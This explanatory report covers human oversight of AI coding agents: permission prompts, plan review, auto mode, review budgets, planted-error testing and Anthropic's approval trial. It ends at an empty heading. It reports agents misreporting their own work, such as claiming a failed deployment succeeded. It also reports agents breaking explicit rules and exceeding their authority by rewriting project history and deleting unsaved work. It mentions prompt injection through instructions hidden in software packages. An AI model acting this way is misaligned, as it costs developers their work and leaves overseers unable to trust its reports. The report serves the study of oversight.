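# How much human review AI agents need in production, and where to spend it

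## AI agents at work and the ways people oversee them

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions through tools, such as running code, changing files, searching the web or sending messages. A chatbot without tools can only return text. The people who put agents to work oversee them by setting limits on what they may do, approving or refusing their plans, watching them run and checking what they produce. Most of the evidence about human oversight of agents comes from software development, where agents have spread quickly. According to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that show coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

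An action, or tool call, is one step that an agent takes through a tool. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works in a loop in which the model gathers context, acts, checks the result and uses it to choose the next step. In Anthropic's example, a four-word instruction to fix failing tests leads to at least six actions: the agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads them, edits the code and runs the tests again. A session is one continuous piece of work, consisting of the instructions, the actions and their results.

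Whether an overseer reviews single actions or whole tasks affects what they can notice. When Anthropic studies agents that customers build on its models, it analyses single tool calls and cannot reconstruct how they fit together, but in Claude Code it can follow the work from start to finish. A person who approves actions one at a time has a similarly narrow view, and may approve steps that each look reasonable but go wrong as a sequence.

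### From instruction to merged change

Suppose a developer wants an agent to fix a login page that rejects valid passwords. She can begin to exercise control before she types the request, by keeping a file of standing instructions in the project and writing deny rules, which block particular tools regardless of the agent's mode.

She may then ask for a plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a proposal. In the usual setup, the program blocks edits to the source code until she approves the proposal. A prompt lets her approve the plan and let the agent work on its own, approve it but check each edit, or answer "No, keep planning" and explain what to change. This step, called plan review, requires her to read one proposal, however many actions follow.

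The software can show the developer permission prompts, which ask her to approve or refuse a single action before it runs. Claude Code's Manual mode does this for most file edits, shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and network requests. Manual used to be the default, but in August 2026 Anthropic began moving users to "auto mode", in which a second model reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. By default, then, the developer no longer sees most individual actions before they run.

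She can still step in while the agent runs. Pressing Esc cancels the current action and leaves the agent waiting. If she types a correction instead, the agent finishes the current action and adjusts before its next step. GitHub's agent, Copilot, has similar controls when it runs on GitHub's own infrastructure. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* describes a log of the agent's reasoning and tool use, a box for redirecting the agent, and a button that stops the session but keeps any changes already pushed to the repository.

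When someone stops an agent late, how much of the damage they can undo depends on what the agent has changed. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the developer can undo a bad edit. It has no such copy of a remote database or a live deployment, so refusing a harmful action on those beforehand is far more useful than interrupting the agent afterwards.

The finished repair goes into a pull request, a proposed set of changes that other people can inspect before anyone merges it into the main code. Output review usually happens here. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* describes two conditions on pull requests from its agent. If a repository requires approvals, the approval of the developer who requested the work does not count, so another reviewer has to look. Automated workflows, which may have access to passwords and other secrets, also wait by default until someone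 clicks to let them run. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that GitHub's AI reviewer can give an approval that counts toward merging, so the first condition no longer guarantees a second human reviewer everywhere. The option is off until an administrator turns it on, and the administrator can limit it to chosen parts of the code.

### Scalable oversight

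Someone could have reviewed the login repair closely at half a dozen points, but a developer who did so at every point would save little by delegating. Researchers study this problem as scalable oversight, which covers methods for using limited human effort to supervise AI work that is too large or too hard to check directly. Size and difficulty are different problems, and the literature has shifted between them.

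*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which later authors cite for the term "scalable oversight", addresses the shortage of time for human review. Its example is an office-cleaning robot. The best measure of success would be the user's opinion after a few hours of inspecting the result, but nobody can spend that long on every training example, so the robot has to learn from quicker checks, such as whether dirt is visible on the floor. A robot that sweeps the mess under a rug would pass that check. The paper proposes making limited oversight go further by combining a few thorough judgments with many quick ones.

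Later work focused more on difficulty. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. In the experiment, non-experts answered hard questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot, and the researchers checked the answers against a key. People working with the chatbot beat the chatbot alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The sample was tiny, with results from four people per task on 100 questions. More important here, the researchers made one of the two tasks too hard by limiting time. Participants could understand the stories they were asked about, but had five minutes for roughly 5,000 words, which ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read.

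The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris thinks the more important oversight problem is a shortage of human time, though he grants that some AI actions may be too subtle for people to understand. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), he describes agents that take so many actions that people can't investigate each one, even though they would eventually understand any one of them with enough investigation. The aim is then to get better oversight from each hour of human time.

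A hypothetical team with 40 hours of reviewing time a week and 2,000 actions to cover has 72 seconds for each. It would miss a flaw that takes ten minutes to find, even if people could understand the flaw. A tool that cut the ten minutes to one would let the team catch it on the same budget. Shlegeris expects this situation to be common because any project with many actions to oversee will spend only a small fraction of its total budget on each. He adds that the first very powerful systems may not be much smarter than people. He thinks it implausible that one of their dangerous actions would go undetected if the entire project scrutinized it, but quite plausible that it would get through the ordinary amount of review. He also separates throughput (too few judgments for the money) from latency (judgments that arrive too late). Latency is worst for permission prompts, since the agent sits idle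 until someone answers.

In the comments on the post, one reader doubted that anyone can understand an action by itself, and asked what there is to understand about an AI's left turn in a maze apart from its whole route. A reply used a pull request as an example. The reviewer has to judge how good the change is and whether it does harm, such as by adding a security hole, but doesn't need to know the best possible solution. To make that judgment, the reviewer may read the full record of the agent's steps. That seems right for code, but the questioner has a point, because the reviewer often has to read much more than one action.

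A more serious objection is that the central case is work people cannot judge, however much they spend on review. One commenter who endorsed the quantitative reading still said that other kinds of difficulty return with "obfuscated arguments", which are roughly arguments whose flaw is too hard to locate. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) goes further and defines the tasks that call for scalable oversight as the ones people struggle to evaluate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) also addresses tasks too complex for people to verify directly. If such tasks dominate, extra hours of review help very little. Shlegeris accepts part of this objection, writing that for a subtle enough action, there is no difference between being unable to afford the check and being unable to perform it.

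The two problems can also come one after the other. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) supposes that researchers have found a way to tell whether any given action is acceptable, and notes that using it on every action would still cost too much. It suggests a cheaper AI judge for most of the work, but warns that cheap judges make more mistakes and that a limited amount of expensive review may miss rare, serious failures. *The Oversight Game* (2025) similarly distinguishes how to oversee an agent from when to do it.

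Most of the everyday work agents do in production could be judged by some available person, given enough time. A competent engineer can tell whether a login fix is sound, for example, but someone has to decide whether the check is worth half an hour. The discussion below covers only this kind of work, not the methods meant for work that no expert can judge.

### What developers do in practice

Developers have already worked out their own ways of rationing attention. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Microsoft researchers Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and twelve used agents daily. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, partly because confidentiality agreements made outsiders reluctant to talk. The study can show what practices exist among heavy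 users at well-funded firms, but not how common they are elsewhere.

The researchers sort the practices into four forms:

- Setting limits beforehand. Developers write standing instructions, list things the agent must never delete, or choose how freely it may act. Some put hours into this and others never touch the default settings.
- Planning jointly with the agent. They draft and revise a plan together, and cut the task into pieces small enough to test separately. One participant, when the plan would not come right, wrote the crucial lines of code himself and handed them over.
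- Watching the agent live, by reading its log or its stated reasoning and intervening when something looks off.
- Reviewing the result afterwards, which participants discussed more than anything else.

The categories partly reflect the interview questions, which asked what people did before, during and after a run. However, participants separated planning from live monitoring without prompting.

Live monitoring was rare. Most participants never deliberately read the agent's reasoning, and those who looked at it mostly glanced. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small. A typical production job ran for between a few dozen seconds and a minute, so there was little to watch.

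Tasks have since grown longer, and newer evidence suggests that explanation is incomplete. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers on their own projects and asked each to draw a diagram of how they supervise. The resulting stages included monitoring and, separately, waiting, during which people supervise another agent, do other work or watch YouTube. The team also analysed 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026, in which some developers said that a good enough plan let them leave agents running for days. In the first 30 threads it coded, the team marked 366 passages about review, 204 about planning and 73 about monitoring. These counts reflect what people write about, which may differ from how they spend their time. Still, longer runs seem to have given developers a reason to leave agents unattended and put more of their effort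 into the plan.

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards also involves a lot of reading. Participants in the Microsoft study found agent-written code slower to read than their own, and whenever they asked for a fix, they felt they had to reread everything in case the agent had changed something else. They used four shortcuts to cope.

The first shortcut is to treat the plan as a faithful account of the work. One participant said he reads the plan, objects if he dislikes something, and does not care what the agent does in between. Others in the same study complained of agents that ignored instructions and went off on tangents, problems this shortcut would miss. The second is to take passing tests as proof that the code is correct. That proof is only as good as the tests, and Dhanorkar and colleagues cite earlier research on patches that passed their tests but were still broken. The third is to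 skim, looking at the list of functions, the agent's summary of its changes, or a diagram the agent drew on request. All three rely on material the agent often helped to make (the plan, the tests, the summary), so a single misunderstanding can affect both the work and the evidence for it.

The fourth shortcut is to trust the agent in areas the reviewer doesn't know well. One participant shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that they "looked legit". Another ran the same request through two agents and was reassured when they agreed. The work would have been hard for these reviewers to judge however long they spent reading it, but a Go programmer could easily have judged the Go code. Whether work is too hard to review or only too expensive therefore depends on which reviewers the organisation is willing to assign.

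The study did not measure how many errors the shortcuts let through. It presents the shortcuts as necessary adaptations by people who cannot read everything, but does not determine which ones are safe.

### Decisions to stop an agent

A person reviewing an agent's work sometimes makes a stop decision, which means refusing, interrupting or halting the agent's plan, action or output. The five kinds of stop decision differ in how much the agent has already done when the person steps in.

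| Kind of stop decision | What the person does | What the agent has already done |
|---|---|---|
| Refused permission | Declines one action at a permission prompt | Earlier actions stand; this one never runs |
| Rejected plan | Sends back or abandons a proposed plan | Explored the project, normally without editing it |
| Mid-run interruption | Halts a session in progress | Part of the task, possibly with lasting effects on outside systems |
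| Rejected output | Declines finished work, such as a pull request | The whole task, though the main code is unchanged |
| Shutdown of a deployment | Takes an agent, or a way of running it, out of service | Perhaps many sessions for many people |

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Users who answer "No, keep planning" go on to say what should change, while those who press Esc may give no explanation. A stop also doesn't always mean the agent is at fault. For example, GitHub suggests stopping a session when the task no longer needs doing.

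Shutdown is the least developed of the five in the coding products. An administrator can disable auto mode for a whole organisation, and sessions already using it leave the mode when the new setting reaches them. Anthropic can also turn the mode off from its own servers. Both measures remove auto mode but leave the agent available. GitHub allows Copilot's agent to be disabled for a repository, which is closer to a true shutdown.

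Several similar events do not count as stop decisions by themselves. When the classifier in auto mode blocks a command, no person made the decision. A deny rule reflects a person's decision, but the person made it in advance, without seeing the case. An agent-initiated stop, where the agent pauses to ask a question, counts only if the person answers with a refusal.

Steering is harder to classify, because a developer who types a correction and lets the agent continue has found a problem without stopping the agent. One participant in the Microsoft study had given up on corrections because the agent never got properly back on track, so he stopped it, rewrote his prompt and started again. If two people notice the same mistake, the log may record a stop for only one of them.

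## Counting the review load and what people do now

An organisation can estimate its daily review load by multiplying the number of items its agents produce by the minutes a person needs to check one, then compare the result with the hours its reviewers have. Suppose a team's agents open 60 pull requests a day, each takes 20 minutes to review, and three engineers can each spare two hours a day. Reviewing everything would take 20 hours, but the engineers have six. They can review 18 pull requests properly or spend six minutes on each of the 60.

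The total depends heavily on what the team counts as an item. If the agent takes 40 actions per pull request, and a person needs 15 seconds to read and answer each permission prompt, approving every action adds ten hours a day. Reading the 60 plans instead, at three minutes each, takes three hours.

Anthropic's study *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimated how long its employees would need just to read everything their agents write. Non-technical staff would need about half the working week. Hochstein's commentary on the study, *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026), lists the weekly figures by department: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. At the assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute,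 the engineering figure equals more than six million words per person per week.

That overstates how much people need to read, because much of an agent's output is intermediate work that nobody would want to check line by line. It also understates the effort of reviewing the parts that matter, since a reviewer of code or a contract has to work out whether it is right as well as read it.

Working hours give another estimate of the review load. By August 2026, agents that Anthropic's employees ran interactively worked six hours for every hour of employee time, so an employee who did nothing but review would have ten minutes for each hour of agent work. Junghwan Park's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean-language summary of the study, reports a ratio of 19 to 1 in the research organisation, which would leave about three minutes. Agent hours include those of all the helper agents that a main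 agent starts. The ratios also assume that employees work 40 hours a week, so the true ratios are lower if they work longer.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers in human-robot interaction faced a similar problem when they asked how many robots one operator could run. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich called this number fan-out. Applied to AI agents, the usual formula is:

agents per person = (time an agent runs unattended + time each interaction takes) / time each interaction takes

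The top line is one cycle, in which the agent works alone and then needs a person. The person is busy only during the second part and can spend the rest of the cycle on other agents.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives realistic values for how long Claude Code runs unattended. It measured turns, which last from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile turn lasted more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September.

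If each check takes five minutes, one person can supervise 5.75 / 5, or 1.15, agents doing 45-second runs. A second agent would add very little, because the first already keeps the person busy 87% of the time. With 45-minute runs, one person can supervise 50 / 5, or ten, agents. Supervising ten agents and checking each one properly therefore requires runs of about 45 minutes, which were very rare in early 2026.

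The formula also makes hasty checks look good because it doesn't account for the errors they miss. Cutting the check from five minutes to two and a half raises the number of agents from ten to 19.

The formula leaves out switching time too. If a reviewer needs two minutes to recall what an agent was doing, and the agent waits meanwhile, each interaction takes seven minutes and one person can handle about seven agents instead of ten. The formula also assumes that agents need help one after another. If ten agents finish together, the last one waits 45 minutes for its check to begin, as long as it ran. Later research on people controlling several drones added waiting time to the formula, which lowers the number that one person can handle.

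Reviewers could limit the harm from queues by taking urgent requests first, but agents are bad at signalling urgency. An engineer whom Hochstein quotes compared agents to children, who ask for help with a juice box as anxiously as with a bleeding finger.

*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that waiting for human input took up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions at Anthropic. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now the bottleneck. However, a high waiting share doesn't prove that people are running too many agents, since even a single agent with a fully attentive supervisor would wait 87% of the time in the 45-second example. Hochstein also points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The organisation may lose nothing if an agent sits idle while someone reads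 its work carefully.

### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic found that as people gain experience with Claude Code, they turn on full automatic approval more often but also interrupt more often. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

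Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and seldom need to interrupt, but those who have turned the prompts off have to step in while the agent is running. That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and that some of the change may be people adjusting the settings to their taste, since Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time.

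The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The sample covered people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the study's publication in mid-February had averaged about five a day. Developers who use the tool less may never adopt the same habits. Users interrupted 9% of turns. In the other 91%, they either saw nothing wrong or weren't looking, and the logs don't show which. The developers in the Microsoft interviews rarely watched their agents live.

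Anthropic also studied a sample of almost a million tool calls by agents that other companies build on its models. Of the calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, 87% showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. People seem to be less involved in the work that is harder to check. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

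Only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. The hypothetical team with 2,000 actions a week and 40 hours of reviewing time would have 16 of these a week. If the team could identify them in advance and reviewed only those, it could spend two and a half hours on each, instead of the 72 seconds it would have if it reviewed every action. However, a reversible action can still do damage before anyone reverses it.

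These figures have serious limits:

- They cover one provider, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering.
- Claude assigned the labels. In manual checks it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so 87% and 67% are upper bounds.
- The data don't separate live work from tests, and they miss any review that customers do after the agent finishes.
- Sampling by tool call gives more weight to jobs with many steps.

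Anthropic published the rejection rates mentioned earlier, 3% for permission prompts and 39% for plans, in August 2026 as part of its case for making auto mode the default. In the same data, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. Many of these rules cover interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything.

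An approval rate of 97% doesn't by itself show that people approve without reading. If 3% of the requested actions are bad, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Its better evidence of inattention is a trial in which 1,053 paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands they saw. The rate also excludes people who turned prompts off because they found them tiresome.

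Time pressure alone could explain much of the quick approval. Anthropic says the prompts present developers with dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Reviewing 200 prompts takes 33 minutes at ten seconds each and almost seven hours at two minutes each. Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so few would have time for the slower pace.

Attention probably explains only part of the difference between rejecting 3% of prompts and 39% of plans. A developer may send back a sound plan because she prefers another approach, but a request to run the tests leaves little room for preference.

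Removing the prompts may also create more output to review. Anthropic reports that among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users ship about 25% more pull requests. If auto mode caused the same increase in the hypothetical team, its 60 pull requests a day would become 75, adding five hours of output review while saving the ten hours spent on prompts. However, the adopters chose the mode themselves, so they may have been more productive anyway.

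### Corrections after the agent has finished

Data from outside the vendors show that people do most of their correcting after the agent stops. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who work in public GitHub repositories and agreed to log their agents' work. In the Claude Code sessions, which make up about 69% of the data, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. After another 45.7%, the user's next message corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure.

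Pushback is thus about ten times as common as interruption. The study doesn't test why, but its other findings suggest several reasons. One is that users have little time to interrupt. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds and 90% ended within a minute and a half, so a user would have to notice a problem and react almost at once, whereas she can take as long as she likes to push back after the turn.

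She also has more information after the agent finishes. A user can't report that a button doesn't work until the agent has built it. With such short turns, she has to wait only a few seconds for the agent to finish, while interrupting it may leave the files half changed.

Different definitions also account for some of the gap. Pushback includes mild corrections and information the user forgot to give, whereas an interruption is a single, abrupt act. If short turns are the main reason for the gap, interruptions should become more common as runs get longer. Anthropic found more interruptions on complex tasks, which fits this explanation, but complex tasks also give agents more chances to go wrong.

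Some interruptions are plan reviews. In 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted, the agent's last action was a request to leave plan mode, although such requests make up only 0.1% of all actions. In these cases, the agent had just finished its plan, and the user redirected it before it could change any code.

When people push back often, reviewers check the same work more than once. Interruptions or pushback follow 50.2% of prompts. If every attempt had that same chance of needing another, an acceptable result would take about two attempts, and five minutes of checking per attempt would become about ten minutes per result. This estimate is rough because a correction may add a new request rather than fix a mistake.

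Users pushed back about as often when the agent wrote virtually all the code as when they wrote some of it themselves. The agent wrote virtually all the code in 41% of sessions, and that share had risen from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. So people who leave the coding to an agent still check something, though they may mainly check what they can see on the screen. Baumann and colleagues ran a program that searches code for security flaws, and it found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines in sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the code, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all of it.

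Anthropic's internal data look more reassuring. Junghwan Park reports that agent-written and human-written code at the company had similar rates of deletion and reversal when the same person committed both in the same month and directory. This comparison controls better for who wrote the code and where, but a flaw leads to a reversal only if someone notices it, so the comparison could miss the kind of security problem that the scanning program found.

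The *SWE-chat* sample consists of early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. The data also excludes sessions where the user abandoned the agent's output entirely, so the worst failures may be missing.

### What goes wrong and who corrects it

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined what developers objected to in 20,574 sessions. Of these, 5,785 came from an early release of *SWE-chat*, so the two studies are not independent. A language model searched the sessions for episodes of "misalignment", defined as breakdowns that become visible when a developer corrects the agent or pushes back. A second pass discarded almost half of the candidates, leaving 16,118. Two human annotators examined 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

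The episodes fall into seven types. One episode can belong to several, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Type of misalignment | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a developer's explicit rule | 38.3% | Turning a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misreading what the developer wanted | 27.0% | Building infinite scroll when asked for pages |
| Misreporting its own work | 22.6% | Claiming that a deployment succeeded when it had failed |
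| Writing faulty code | 17.8% | Breaking a feature that used to work |
| Misdiagnosing the project | 11.6% | Treating a fault in one file as a cache problem |
| Going beyond the request | 10.2% | Changing code when asked only for an explanation |
| Issuing malformed commands | 2.9% | Running a check against the wrong target |

The third row is a problem for developers who save time by reading the agent's summary. The overall rate of misalignment per turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but false reports and broken rules made up a growing share of the remaining misalignment.

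In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. Most of those 11 involved agents exceeding their explicit authority, for example by rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work. A model assigned these severity ratings, and they are not very reliable because they matched the experts' labels only 64% of the time.

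Only 9.3% of episodes have a resolution visible in the logs. In 91.5% of those 1,504 episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%. Tang and colleagues conclude that safety currently depends on developers catching problems as they arise.

The 91.5% is less striking than it looks because the data include an episode only if a developer objects. They leave out mistakes the agent fixed before a developer objected and mistakes the developer fixed in an editor without comment. The figures therefore can't show what share of all errors people catch, or how many nobody noticed.

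Misalignment comes in clusters. After a session with misalignment, the next session in the same project also had it 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without it. So a team that staffs its reviews for an average day will fall behind on days with more misalignment.

Misalignment was less frequent per turn in command-line sessions, where developers tend to delegate broader tasks, than in code editors. But when it did damage, the damage reached external systems in 7.8% of command-line cases, compared with 1.6% in editors.

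### Time spent managing agents

Supervising agents also creates work that per-item estimates of review load leave out, such as writing instructions and building dashboards, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of Anthropic employees' interactive Claude sessions. Hochstein reports that the infrastructure group had the highest share, at 29%.

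These shares come from an automated classifier applied to a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries, according to Junghwan Park. It identified sessions in which people wrote reusable instructions for Claude, planned or reviewed other agents' work, monitored agents, or documented how to work with them. Because the shares count sessions, they give little information about hours. They also mix review with setup and leave out review that people do without Claude. For example, the 22% doesn't include an engineer reading a pull request by herself.

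There is less evidence from fields other than software. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025), a survey of practitioners cited by Anthropic, found that production agents tend to be simple and work under human supervision. If simple agents also run only briefly, the fan-out formula implies that each person can supervise very few of them.

Checks may also take longer outside software. Reviewers can often test code by running it, but Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. If each of 60 daily items needed an hour from a lawyer instead of 20 minutes from an engineer, the daily review load would rise from 20 hours to 60.

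## Measuring what human reviewers catch

A team can know exactly how many hours it spends on review without knowing how many errors those hours catch. Its approval records won't help much, because three unknown quantities determine how often reviewers refuse something:

refusal rate = base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false-stop rate

The 3% refusal rate for Claude Code's permission prompts could mean that users refused every bad request and no safe ones. It could also mean that 10% of requests were bad and users caught three in ten of them, so that 7% of all requests were bad and got through. Or almost no requests could have been bad, and users refused safe ones out of caution or preference. More approval data can't distinguish these cases. To measure the catch rate, someone has to know which items are bad before the reviewer sees them, and the simplest way is to plant bad items.

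### Planting known errors

For at least two decades, airports have used software that inserts prerecorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of real passengers' bags, records whether the screener reacts, and gives immediate feedback. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these insertions, shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years. Screeners' scores on the planted images predicted how well they did in covert tests, where people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests planting known errors in agents' output for the same purpose.

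Airports typically plant images of threats in the scans of 1% to 4% of bags. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences between them. That is enough for a first indication of a screener's performance. If a low score has consequences for the screener, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. By their formula, reaching 0.9 would take roughly 390 images.

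A reviewer who answers 200 permission prompts a day, 2% of them planted, would see 100 planted prompts in 25 working days. At the same rate, someone who reviews six pull requests a day would need more than three years to see 100 planted ones. A small team reviewing finished work therefore has to pool its results and settle for a team average. If three engineers review 18 pull requests a day between them and 4% are planted, they will review 30 planted ones in about two months. Those 30 will take ten hours to review, plus the time to write them. If the engineers catch 24 of the 30, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from 63% to 90%, which is wide but would rule out a catch rate of 20%.

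Planted errors should vary in difficulty. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) found that cabin-baggage screeners caught so many of the planted images that their scores hardly distinguished one screener from another. The errors should also look real, because reviewers may otherwise learn to recognise planted errors instead of real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners judged that 34% of planted images had visible flaws or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. In software, a command to wipe the production database during a job to change a button's colour would be similarly implausible. Past failures from the team's own projects would make better material.

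Planting errors also probably makes reviewers more alert, because people overlook rare targets more often than common ones. This helps while the planting lasts, but a catch rate measured with 3% planted errors may overstate the share reviewers would catch without planting, when only one item in a thousand is bad.

The software can keep a planted permission prompt harmless by changing only the text the reviewer sees, holding the agent until the reviewer answers, and then revealing the test and showing the real request. Airport systems do much the same by making a screener who spots a planted image examine the bag again without it. A planted pull request needs to be blocked from merging even if the reviewer approves it, and someone should reveal that it is a test before colleagues build on it.

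The team also needs to count false stops, since a reviewer who refuses everything will catch every bad action. In the checked-baggage system that Hofer and Schwaninger studied, half the planted images showed harmless bags. Screeners differed a lot in how readily they raised the alarm. In cabin baggage, where the system planted only threats, screeners flagged between 0% and 19% of the other bags, although some of the flagged bags may have held real prohibited items.

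Signal detection theory combines the two rates into one measure of how well a reviewer tells bad from good:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-stop rate)

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A reviewer who catches 80% of bad items and wrongly stops 2% of good ones scores 2.9. One who catches 90% but wrongly stops 19% scores only 2.2, because they catch more bad items mostly by rejecting more items overall. The most informative harmless items closely resemble dangerous ones. For example, a command that deletes a temporary folder looks much like one that deletes the source code.

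Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers could reuse the scores in performance reviews, and that people tend to game any score that becomes a target. Reporting only team averages would reduce the first two risks, and small teams will rarely have enough data for individual scores anyway.

### Anthropic's trial of permission prompts

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic used a planted command to compare it with people. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it.

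Testers refused the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It caught 800 that testers approved, while testers caught only 6 that it allowed. Those figures determine the rest of the table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

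Of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, the testers caught about one in twenty. Adding their review after the automated check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to show it. People who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start, but fatigue is still the most natural explanation.

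With this many testers, chance can't explain the low human catch rate, but the rate may not apply to developers at work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, while a developer who knows which folders matter has more reason to look and a better idea of what to look for. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful, and the command was clearly dangerous, so they might have caught subtler ones less often. The true figure for working developers could be higher or lower than 13.6%.

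The comparison with auto mode is weaker evidence than the human result. Anthropic sells the product and ran the trial to support a decision about it. Anthropic gives no false-stop rate for the humans or for auto mode, so the trial can't show which was better at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. The 89% also depends on the choice of commands. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which proposes a rival approval system, agents under auto mode did harm in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks in one test set.

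Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Using real sessions avoids the problem of the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, and the percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the systems flagged in each mode.

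On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constant approval requests don't keep people safe and thought auto mode was better. But he noted that it still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. His main worry was malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. For example, a software package could contain instructions to fetch "model files" with a tool that actually steals data, and he couldn't see how any version of auto mode would catch that. He would rather run agents without access to anything they could use to do harm.

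The trial covers only permission prompts, and reviewers may treat other work differently. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference is small enough to be chance. Because these are self-reports, they don't give a catch rate for code review or action approval, but they are a reason to measure the two separately.

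Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That makes sense if the review is a separate, deliberate check. The trial gives little reason to expect the same person to catch much when the change is the sixtieth prompt they have read that afternoon.

### Fatigue and loss of skill

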